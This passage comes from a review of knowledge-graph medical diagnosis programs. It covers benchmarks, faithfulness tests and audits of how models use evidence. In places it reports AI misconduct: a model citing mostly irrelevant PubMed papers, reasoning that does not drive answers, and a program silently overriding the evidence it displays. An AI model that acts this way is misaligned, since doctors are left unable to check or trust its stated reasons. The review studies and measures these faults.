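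Graph reasoning raised the success rate on these edited cases from 29% to 36%, a change too large to put down to chance. Learned experience then raised baseline accuracy by another 14 points but barely changed the success rate on edited cases, which was 35%. The trap rate fell from 38% to 34%, but the share of cases in which the program named a third disease, neither the original diagnosis nor the correct one, rose from 26% to 31%. The program repeated the original diagnosis less often without being right more often. A wrong diagnosis of pneumonia in the young man's edited case, for example, would still have improved the trap rate.

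These success rates are not perfectly comparable, because each program's rate is based on its own set of solved originals. A program that solves more originals is probably also tested on harder edited cases, so the 35% may understate ECR-Agent's ability. MDAgents also reached 35%, but on fewer than half as many pairs.

The trap rate also affects how stronger models appear to perform on the test. Chen and colleagues argue that more capable models have stronger expectations and are therefore more likely to miss evidence that contradicts them. GPT-5 does have a higher trap rate than Qwen3-32B, and in over a third of its errors its reasoning never mentioned the deciding finding. But the two models got the edited case right equally often. GPT-5's trap rate was higher because more of its wrong answers were the original disease rather than a third one. The argument fits Gemini 2.5 Pro better, since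 it was right only 20% of the time.

All the scores are low in absolute terms. Choosing at random between the two diseases involved, separately for each case, would give a baseline accuracy of 50% and a robust accuracy of 25%, slightly above ECR-Agent's 24.2%. ECR-Agent has to choose from 49 diseases, which is harder, but even when it identifies the first disease correctly, it misses the edited finding or gives it too little weight in most cases.

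### How fair was the comparison?

ECR-Agent had learned from 853 labelled cases produced by the same procedure as the test cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes. The other programs received no examples. A fairer test would have given Qwen3-32B the same 853 cases, for instance by showing it the most similar ones before each diagnosis.

The version with graph reasoning only didn't have this advantage, and it still beat plain Qwen3-32B by 15 points on the original cases. However, it also searched PubMed and OpenTargets and read each case several times. The extra model calls probably don't explain the whole gain, since MDAgents also makes many calls and did worse than the plain model. The literature search could explain all of it. Chen and colleagues did not test a version that received the same search results as ordinary text, so we can't attribute the gain to the graph itself.

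In every original case chosen for the test, DDXPlus gives the true disease and its rival almost the same probability. If those probabilities were correct, no program could get more than about half of the cases right, but ECR-Agent got 69.5%. Either the probabilities are wrong, or the program learned something about how DDXPlus generates its patients. The young man's case suggests that the probabilities are sometimes wrong. In the original version, he and a relative had each already had a collapsed lung, yet DDXPlus gave an embolism about the same probability as another collapse. But training raised accuracy on the original cases by 14 points without improving it on the edited ones, as one would expect if the program had learned patterns specific to the dataset.

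Near-ties also make the scoring harsh. If a program names the rival disease for both versions, its answer is correct for the edited case and reasonable for the original, but the program gets no credit on any of the three measures.

The edited cases may not always justify the new diagnosis. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models each tried to make small edits to 150 medical questions that would change the answer, and only 25.3% of the 900 attempts were valid. The most common fault was that the answer stayed the same. MedEinst's edits should be much better, because they draw on lists of typical findings and went through two checks.

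In one check, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro voted on each edited case, which needed two of the three votes to pass. All three models also took the test. The vote should have helped them, because it removed cases whose intended diagnosis they rejected, but none of them had a robust accuracy above 16%. As judges, though, they were given the intended diagnosis and had to decide only whether it was plausible and likely, not whether it was *more* likely than the original one. An edited case could pass even if both diseases fitted it equally well, as they did in the corrected tally for the young man.

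In the other check, four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% acceptable. They too could see the diagnoses they were judging, so their approval doesn't show how many doctors would have reached those diagnoses unaided. Having a group of doctors diagnose the edited cases without seeing those diagnoses would show how many of the models' "errors" are really errors.

### Do the present, absent and missing labels help?

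MedEinst doesn't settle this question, because Chen and colleagues did not test ECR-Agent without the labels. The edits also typically replace one present finding with another, so a program that confused absent findings with missing ones could still score well. A better test would use three versions of each case: the patient has the finding, denies it, or doesn't mention it.

There is some evidence that models misuse negative findings in DDXPlus cases. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, tested five small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model different subsets of a patient's findings and measured how its preference among the possible diagnoses changed. Five medical reviewers then examined 130 of the strongest effects and judged 11 medically invalid. All 11 came from a group of 20 that involved negated or absent findings.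 For example, adding the finding that a patient had not travelled recently increased some models' support for a diagnosis of asthma attack.

The sample contained a deliberately high share of suspicious effects, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate. Suspected misuse of negative findings made up only about 2% of the total strength of the effects Liao and colleagues measured across all the DDXPlus cases. Better handling of absent findings might therefore correct few diagnoses in this dataset. It could matter more in real notes, which contain more denials than DDXPlus's short symptom lists.

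All the models in the MedEinst comparison are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones. Stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes, which would leave fewer for a graph to correct.

### Graph knowledge and real hospital notes

DR.KNOWS, an earlier system, adds a graph to a language model without ECR-Agent's many other steps. Gao (2025), in *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, built it on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large American collection of linked medical vocabularies. A physician chose 107 of the collection's 270 relations as relevant to diagnosis. DR.KNOWS starts from the medical terms in a note, follows the graph's edges for up to two steps, ranks the resulting paths by how well they fit the patient, and adds the best ones to the language model's prompt.

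Gao tested this on notes from intensive-care patients. The table shows F1 scores (out of 100) for how well the medical concepts in the predicted diagnoses match those in the doctors' own list. T5 is a family of small Google models that Gao fine-tuned on labelled notes. The ChatGPT version used GPT-3.5.

| Model | Without graph paths | With graph paths |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| Flan-T5 | 25.3 | 27.4 |
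| Clinical-T5 | 19.6 | 23.2 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| ChatGPT, five examples | 21.0 | 26.0 |

The paths helped every model, but DR.KNOWS had learned from labelled notes which paths lead to the right diagnoses. ChatGPT was given at most five examples, so part of its gain may come from DR.KNOWS's training. The T5 models had learned from the same kind of notes, so their gain of only 1.6 to 3.6 points is a fairer comparison.

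Two medical professionals also compared ChatGPT's answers for 92 notes. They rated the reasoning as correct in 55% of answers with the graph and 50% of those without it. The answers with the graph omitted diagnoses more often (16% against 10%), but this difference could be due to chance.

*LogosKG* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, suggests that the benefit depends on the data. It uses a graph to revise a model's diagnoses in two rounds. In the first, the program deletes any diagnosis that the graph doesn't connect to the patient's findings within a set number of steps. In the second, the model can add diseases that the graph suggests. With GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, the gains were mostly limited on real hospital notes and clearer on DDXPlus. Good results on DDXPlus, including ECR-Agent's, may therefore not carry over to hospital patients.

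One of their cases shows both effects. The patient had newly diagnosed diabetes with ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The model listed five diagnoses, but not diabetes. The first round deleted kidney stones and low blood volume but kept asthma, and the second added diabetes. Deleting a diagnosis because the graph lacks a link is a closed-world reading, and Cheng and colleagues note that it can remove relevant diagnoses.

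### Do causal features improve predictions?

*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models predict better when given only the causes of an outcome. The study used intensive-care records to predict seven outcomes, such as death in hospital and sepsis. Three algorithms searched the records for direct and indirect causes of each outcome, and six language models then made predictions from only the features found.

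This often made the predictions worse. One algorithm's features helped three open-weight models, but no method helped consistently. Letting the language models revise the lists of causes also gave mixed results. With one revised list, a Gemini Pro model's average c-statistic fell from 0.657 to 0.640 on one dataset, while the small Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.637 to 0.645. But Qwen3-8B's F1 score fell from 0.521 to 0.473.

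This result isn't surprising, because prediction depends on association. A low reading from an oxygen sensor doesn't cause a patient's death, but it helps predict it, and a program that keeps only causes may discard it. The algorithms' lists may also have been wrong, and the records don't include a true causal graph to check them against. Wang, You and colleagues studied prognosis rather than diagnosis, and they removed information from the models instead of adding a graph to the full record. Their results are a reason to keep non-causal findings, but provide little evidence about whether a disease graph helps with diagnosis.

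### Graph, plain text or nothing

Many other studies test graphs on medical exam questions. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, reviewed 25 that used UMLS and then retrained two of the older systems, QA-GNN and GreaseLM, with different versions of the graph. They tested both on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. QA-GNN scored 37.5% to 38.7% with six versions of the graph and 37.4% with an empty one. GreaseLM scored 37.7% to 39.3% with non-empty graphs and 36.7% with an empty one.

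One reason is that the graph was often unrelated to the question. QA-GNN looks for paths from terms in the question to terms in each answer, but in the test data its software found no medical concept in 58.8% of the answers. For those answers, the code inserted ethanol as a placeholder, whatever the question was about. The published papers did not mention this.

Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues also gave graph facts to ten newer models, but reported results only for questions that a model had first answered wrongly. The results therefore don't show how many correct answers the graph facts would have made wrong. This matters because added information can correct some answers and make others wrong, as the labels in EpiKG did.

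Retrieved information can also override a correct diagnosis. In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a conventional classifier made the first diagnosis and a language model then used retrieved text to write the assessment. The classifier was right in 88 of 96 cases, but the final text mentioned the true diagnosis in only 69, mainly because the language model instead gave an alternative that the retrieved text seemed to support.

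Smaller models seem to benefit more from graphs than larger ones. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) reports that retrieval from a UMLS graph raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on biomedical questions by a relative 6% to 7%. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026), Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues tested seven models on questions about Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes. On one of their two sets of questions, the larger models often did as well or better without a graph. Combining several graphs often lowered accuracy because it brought in irrelevant facts. The team wrote the questions from the same graphs, which should have made the graphs look more useful than they are.

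The clearest test with strong models is *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026). They tested four OpenAI models on MedQA, using two methods to retrieve facts from PrimeKG, the graph that merges 20 databases. In the simpler one, a program finds entries similar to the question and adds the facts linked to them. In the other, an agent writes its own database queries. They then repeated the agent test with a graph of invented drugs and diseases, which no model could have learned about. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give about 25%.

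| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, simple method | MedQA, agent | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

PrimeKG made no clear difference to any model's accuracy, even though 82% of the agent's queries returned results, probably because the models could already supply the facts without it. With 150 to 200 questions each, the tests could have missed a gain of a few points. Both researchers work for the company that makes the graph database they used, so they had no obvious motive to understate its value.

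In a further test with 80 questions about 40 invented facts, a model scored 20% alone and 100% when given either the relevant passage or a graph built from it. The graph was no more accurate than the passage, but the program had to extract each fact only once and could then answer repeat questions without a language model.

Models can sometimes answer questions about new facts without help. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs approved in 2026, the models got about 84% right unaided, mostly by inferring a drug's use from its name.

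Exam questions supply the relevant findings and a short list of answers, so they don't test whether a graph can help a program identify findings missing from a note. Results on these questions suggest that a disease graph will add little to a strong model if it contains only textbook facts. A graph is more likely to help if it contains information the model has never seen, such as how often one hospital's notes mention sweating in patients who have it. One example is Dai and colleagues' CDEG, which stores evidence from a program's own failed and successful diagnoses. However, plain-text lessons from past cases achieved more than half of CDEG's gain without a graph.

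## Does the graph show how the model reached its diagnosis?

A graph that doesn't make a strong model more accurate could still be useful if it let a doctor see why the program chose a diagnosis. Developers often call graph-based programs interpretable, which can mean any of three things:

- The graph is readable, so a doctor can find each finding, its status and its links to the candidate diseases.
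- The graph is correct, so the statuses match the patient's record and the links match medical knowledge.
- The graph determined the answer, so different contents could have led to a different diagnosis.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer, so it concerns only the last of these properties. A graph can have any of the three without the others. ECR-Agent's evidence sheet for the young man with chest pain is easy to read but contains several errors. QMR-DT's graph lacked an arrow from thyroid cancer to a raised hormone level, but it did determine the ranking, so its developers could trace the mistake to the missing arrow. A correct graph that the model ignores is harder to notice, because the graph and the diagnosis will usually agree.

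### Tracing an edge to its source

A doctor can check a graph more easily if every edge is linked to a publication. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) built such a graph for six rare nerve and muscle diseases and had GPT-4.1 write clinical answers from it. All 203 PubMed papers cited in these answers were relevant. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to cite papers without a graph, and only 15.3% of the 577 PubMed IDs it gave belonged to relevant papers. Most of the rest belonged to real papers in unrelated fields, so a doctor who checked only that a paper exists would be misled.

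A relevant paper doesn't necessarily support the claim it is cited for. GPT-4.1 compared 200 of the claims with the abstracts they cited. The abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the other 46%, the abstract covered the same topic but did not state the claim. The paper's headline figure of 99% "claim-support agreement" includes that 46%.

Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 overlapping source material as plain text without PubMed numbers, so the model had none to copy. It gave no verifiable citations, and they conclude from this that traceability requires a graph. A fairer comparison would have put the PubMed number beside each passage.

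Even with the graph, only 37% of the claims carried a citation. Ahmed and colleagues count the others as traceable too, because the program stores the edges the model received, about 181 per case. This assumes the model took its claims from those edges and not from memory, which a list of edges can't establish.

### Why a model can ignore its graph

QMR-DT calculates its diagnosis from only the findings and its stored numbers, so changing a finding from unobserved to absent must change the odds of every disease that can cause it. ECR-Agent's language model, by contrast, can repeat its initial diagnosis regardless of what the graph contains.

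In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do something similar, using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, the model fills in a checklist, and the grade is the total for the items marked true. The researchers changed the checklist but not the student's answer, then asked the model for the grade again. A model that relies on the checklist should give the new total.

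The table shows how often two of the 12 models gave an answer that matched the structure before the edit, and how often their answers matched both before and after it.

| Task | Qwen3 32B, before | Qwen3 32B, before and after | Llama 3.1 70B, before | Llama 3.1 70B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 85% | 75% | 70% | 64% |
| Checking facts | 85% | 50% | 81% | 59% |
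| Checking statements against a table | 57% | 47% | 47% | 35% |
| Predicting what a computer program outputs | 66% | 24% | 60% | 43% |

Qwen3 32B did worst after the edit on the programming task, probably because it could work out the output from the code and ignore the altered steps. If the same holds in medicine, a model that already knows a disease well would be most likely to bypass a disease graph. That would fit the results of Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, whose models did no better on exam questions with a medical graph than without one.

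Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is discouraging for a doctor who hopes to improve the diagnosis by fixing a wrong entry. However, the corrections were made in cases that the model had got wrong, which may have been harder in other ways.

Stronger instructions to use the structure helped only a little, but the problem largely disappeared when the model had to pass the structure to a tool that computed the answer. None of the tasks involved diagnosis, and the models ran without extended reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ in current medical agents.

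Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, found the same contrast with graphs. They gave Llama 3.1 70B multi-step general-knowledge questions and a graph of how the steps depend on one another. In one version, they just included the graph in the prompt. In another, a program followed the edges and calculated the probability of each answer from the model's answers to the individual steps.

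Liu and colleagues then replaced the correct edges with ones that a model had proposed, on 446 questions where the two sets differed. They scored answers by word overlap with the right answer. The score went from 0.622 to 0.620 when the graph was in the prompt, and from 0.657 to 0.599 when the program calculated with the graph. The model that was given the graph in its prompt seems to have hardly used the edges.

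Calculating with the graph made the program more vulnerable to wrong edges but easier to debug. In 70% of the cases where its final answer was wrong, the reasoning first failed at the intermediate step with the lowest confidence. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a similar vulnerability in a program that checks medical statements against a graph. That program became less accurate when the researchers deleted 20% of the nodes or inserted false edges.

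### Reasoning that doesn't follow the case

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasoning that models write before answering medical exam questions follows the facts in those questions. The researchers made small edits to the questions, such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", and had the models answer again.

Across 11 open models, 72.9% of edits to the age, sex, severity or negation in a question were not reflected in the model's reasoning and did not change its answer. One edit changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about the chronic form, but Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

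Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable, since it remained defensible in 98.5% of the 197 edited questions that two clinicians reviewed. A model could also take account of a change without mentioning it. Xu, Gao and colleagues therefore damaged the reasoning itself, for example by deleting a step, and had the model continue from there. Typical accuracy across 14 models hardly changed.

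They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer. It can still be true and help a reader check the answer. They reserve "unfaithful" for reasoning that misdescribes what drove the answer. Most of the models were small and from 2024 or 2025.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a smaller clinical test with a similar result. Only about 10% of reasoning steps individually affected the answer, and removing steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them.

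A graph that a model draws while answering could also play no part in reaching the answer. Liu and colleagues treat such graphs as output rather than a record of the model's hidden process, since a model may draw one after it has settled on an answer. They grade the connections between intermediate questions separately from the answers to those questions. When they supplied the questions, GPT-5 connected them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.981, but its answers scored only 0.468. The answer score penalises correct answers that are worded differently, but the results still show that a graph can have correct connections and wrong statements.

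### What should happen when someone edits a finding or an edge?

To test faithfulness, researchers can change one thing and compare the program's response with what the graph implies. Take the earlier example, in which D and E are equally likely and a finding occurs in 80% of patients with D and 20% of patients with E. If silence is uninformative, the graph implies these results:

| Edit | Probability of D |
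|---|---|
| None; the finding is present | 80% |
| Change the finding to absent | 20% |
| Change it to "not specified" | 50% |
| Delete it | 50% |
| Leave it present, but swap the two frequencies in the graph | 20% |

A program that calculates from the graph will reproduce every row. If a language model gives 80% in every row, neither the finding nor the edge is affecting its answer. If it gives 50% for an absent finding, it is treating an explicit "no" as if the finding were missing. If its answer changes between a finding marked "not specified" and one that has been deleted, the wording is affecting the answer, since the finding is missing in both cases.

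The paired cases in MedEinst have different texts, which changes both the model's first guess and the graph, so either change could explain a new diagnosis. To test the graph's effect alone in the young man's case, researchers could keep the text and first guess the same and mark only the old clot's node as absent. If ECR-Agent still chose pulmonary embolism, something other than that node would have been enough to produce the diagnosis. Nobody seems to have published this test.

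A program's stated reasons can guide which edit to make. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) takes this approach with programs that match patients to clinical trials. When a program rejects a patient, a language model makes the smallest changes to the patient's chart that remove the stated reasons. The edited chart is checked, and the program runs again. If it still rejects the patient, the stated reasons were not the whole explanation.

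An unchanged answer can also be correct. The program in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) calculates from a causal graph, and corrupting an edge outside the part relevant to the question does not change its decision. *MissDiag* (2026) deletes edges from general knowledge graphs. Deletions next to the answer did the most consistent harm, while some others made no difference or helped. A good test therefore edits something that is decisive according to the graph, and records the probabilities as well as the top diagnosis.

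*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that a changed answer doesn't prove faithfulness either. The edit may simply have confused the model.

### Tests on programs that use medical graphs

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) explains a program's answers to medical exam questions by removing parts of a graph. The program finds a path between the terms in a question, turns it into text and uses that text to look for documents. In the paper's example, a baby's missing kidneys caused too little amniotic fluid, which left the lungs underdeveloped. The question is whether doctors call this an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome.

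The right answer is "sequence", because each problem leads to the next. The program answered "association", using a path that ran through high blood pressure in a newborn's lungs. When Balanos and colleagues removed that node, the answer changed to "sequence", so the explanation for users describes the node as "the most important condition for answering the question". The node seems to have led the program to the wrong answer, but a user could easily take the explanation as medical support for that answer. Removing the node also left an arrow with nothing at one end, so the answer may have changed because the path was garbled.

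Balanos and colleagues report which kind of removal from the graph had the most effect in each of 128 examples from one set of exam questions. Removing a whole link with its end points had the most effect in 57 examples, removing a single node in 41, and removing a single edge in 30. These counts don't show how often the answer stayed the same after a removal.

*GraphMed-LT* (2025), which is closer to diagnosis, describes a program that questions a patient and keeps the answers in a graph. Its developers corrupted 20% of the graph's contents in several ways. Wrong relations between nodes reduced accuracy most, and irrelevant facts from the literature reduced it least. The program passes information along the edges as part of its calculation, so a wrong relation directly affects the result. The test shows that the graph influences the diagnoses, but because it measured only overall accuracy,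 it doesn't show whether each diagnosis changes as the edges imply it should.

Comparing accuracy with and without the graph is a cruder test, but it can show that a model doesn't need the graph. In *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give the number of steps between two nodes, which is a question only about the graph. On a biomedical graph, the model scored 57.8% with the graph and 57.1% without it, while guessing would score 20%. It had presumably learned to estimate the distance from other clues.

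Ahmed and colleagues inserted 15 false statements into the evidence from their graph, and their program overrode 80% of them. They present this as a safety feature, and a doctor would prefer a program that doesn't repeat errors. But when the program overrides a false statement, its answer no longer follows from the evidence it displays. A program could keep the safety benefit and make the override visible by flagging for the doctor any edge it overrides.

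Dai and colleagues checked the evidence in their graph on GPT-5.5, but other models made the diagnoses in their main test. An edge showing what once influenced GPT-5.5 therefore doesn't establish why another model chose a diagnosis.

### An audit of how models use evidence

The most detailed study of individual findings is the audit by Liao and colleagues, which used five small open models without a graph. For each of 500 DDXPlus cases, they selected eight findings and showed the model every possible subset of them. The model chose from a lettered list of diagnoses, and they recorded the log-probability s that it gave to each letter. The margin of a diagnosis d, when the model sees a set of findings T, is:

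v(T) = s(d) − the highest s among the other diagnoses

A positive margin means that the model prefers d. To measure what several findings do together, beyond their separate effects, Liao and colleagues calculated the interaction of a set of findings S:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), over all subsets T of S

|S| and |T| are the numbers of findings in each set. For two findings, the formula takes the margin with both, subtracts the margin with each one alone and adds back the margin with neither. In an invented example, the diagnosis is an asthma attack:

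| Findings shown | Margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 |
| Wheezing | 0.5 |
| No recent travel | −0.9 |
| Both | 1.6 |

The interaction is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 1.0. Wheezing alone raises the margin by 1.5 and the lack of travel alone raises it by 0.1, but together they raise it by 2.6. The lack of travel therefore increases the effect of wheezing, which makes no medical sense.

In a network with only diseases D and E, two findings that are independent given the disease have an interaction of zero, because each adds the logarithm of its own likelihood ratio. With more candidate diseases, large interactions are often legitimate, because a finding can strengthen the case for a rival disease or repeat what another finding has already shown. Such competition and cancellation made up 47% of the total interaction strength in the DDXPlus cases. Liao and colleagues therefore needed people to decide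 which interactions were errors.

The medical reviewers examined 130 interactions without knowing which model had produced each one. They judged 111 valid and 8 questionable. The other 11 were the misuses of negative findings, such as "no recent travel" supporting a diagnosis of an asthma attack. The same finding also supported allergic sinusitis and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, and details about a rash affected the diagnosis of a groin hernia.

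Testing one finding at a time would have revealed none of the 11, and testing pairs would have revealed four. The search for interactions covered at most three findings at a time, so there may be further errors that involve four or more.

Hiding a finding by deleting it gave quite different results from hiding it by writing "not specified". The table shows the average number of suspicious interactions per case across 200 cases.

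| Model | Finding deleted | "Not specified" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.38 | 2.17 |
| MedGemma 4B | 1.60 | 0.86 |
| BioMistral 7B | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| Med42 8B | 1.38 | 0.87 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.61 | 0.14 |

For BioMistral, changing the wording removed almost nine in ten of the suspicious interactions. Many of them therefore depended on how the researchers hid the finding. A program that recorded each finding as present, absent or missing and calculated from those records would treat both prompts alike.

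Liao and colleagues also tested whether suspicious findings decide the diagnosis. They deleted "no recent travel", marked it as unspecified or changed it to recent travel. In cases where the models had diagnosed the patient correctly and seemed to rely on this finding, the edits had a strong effect 11.6% of the time, versus 5.6% in comparison cases. The edits changed the rank of the correct disease only 0.7% of the time. In a hernia case, deleting the rash details raised the margin for hernia and left its rank unchanged.

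A relevant finding can also have too much influence. In one Qwen case, removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, lowered the margin for that disease by 9.5 but did not change the top diagnosis. In a BioMistral case, removing it lowered the margin by 6.1 and changed the top diagnosis.

The reviewed sample can't be used to estimate an error rate, and suspected misuse of negative findings accounted for only about 2% of the total interaction strength. The models were also small and only chose letters from a list, so larger models that write full answers may behave differently. The method would still suit a graph-based program well, because the graph predicts which findings should raise or lower each margin.

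### Do models cite real causal paths?

In *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 can report the causal steps behind a choice of heart treatment. Their graph has 117 nodes and 257 statements, each with its own identifier. One path runs from a blood pressure drug to the enzyme it blocks, then to the hormone system that enzyme belongs to, then to lower blood pressure and fewer heart attacks and strokes.

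The researchers generated 80 scenarios from the graph and gave each one to the model with four different prompts. They could score 313 of the 320 answers. A claim counts as unsupported if nothing in the supplied part of the graph matches it.

| Graph content in the prompt | Correct treatment | F1 for causal steps | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | – | – |
| Facts and sources, no full causal paths | 87.3% | 0.579 | 25.9% |
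| Causal paths | 80.8% | 0.808 | 19.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 0.838 | 11.4% |

The model chose the right treatment most often without the graph, but this doesn't show that the graph led to worse choices. One group of scenarios deliberately gave too little evidence. The model identified this with every prompt, but when the prompt included any part of the graph, all its treatment choices in this group were counted as wrong. When the prompt included both kinds of graph content, these scenarios accounted for all nine of the model's errors, and it chose correctly in the other 70 scenarios.

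The scores for causal steps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompts with causal paths included the correct path and its identifiers, which the model could copy. With causal paths alone, its treatment accuracy and its precision, recall and F1 for causal steps were all 80.8%, as one would expect if it usually copied the whole path or none of it. The version without a graph had no identifiers to cite, so it couldn't score at all on causal steps.

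The pilot therefore measures whether a model can report a path it was given. To test whether the path influenced the model's choice of treatment, Mumtaz and colleagues could change one step, for example by stating that the drug raises blood pressure, and see whether the model still recommends the drug.

### What a reviewing doctor can do with the graph

A graph that did not determine the answer can still help a doctor assess it. In the young man's case, a doctor who sees the old clot in the graph can confirm it in the note and order a scan, whatever led the model to suggest an embolism. But the doctor can't assume that fixing an error in the graph would also correct the program.

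Three neurologists rated Ahmed and colleagues' graph-based answers between 0.67 and 1.65 points higher for verifiability than the alternatives. They found the answers easier to check, but the ratings don't show whether they would catch more mistakes. A readable graph could even make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. To test this directly, researchers could plant errors in some answers, show the answers to one group of doctors with the graph and another without it, and count the errors each group found. They should also count the correct diagnoses that each group wrongly rejected.

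Ahmed and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act, American guidance on decision support and the World Health Organization all require independent verification of AI recommendations. The American requirement is narrower. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Regulators may treat a program that fails this condition as a device, but it isn't banned.

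The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to allow a person to override them. These duties have not yet taken effect for medical devices. Neither law requires developers to edit a graph and check whether the diagnosis changes, so doctors could review a clear, well-sourced graph even though no one has tested whether the program's recommendations depend on it.
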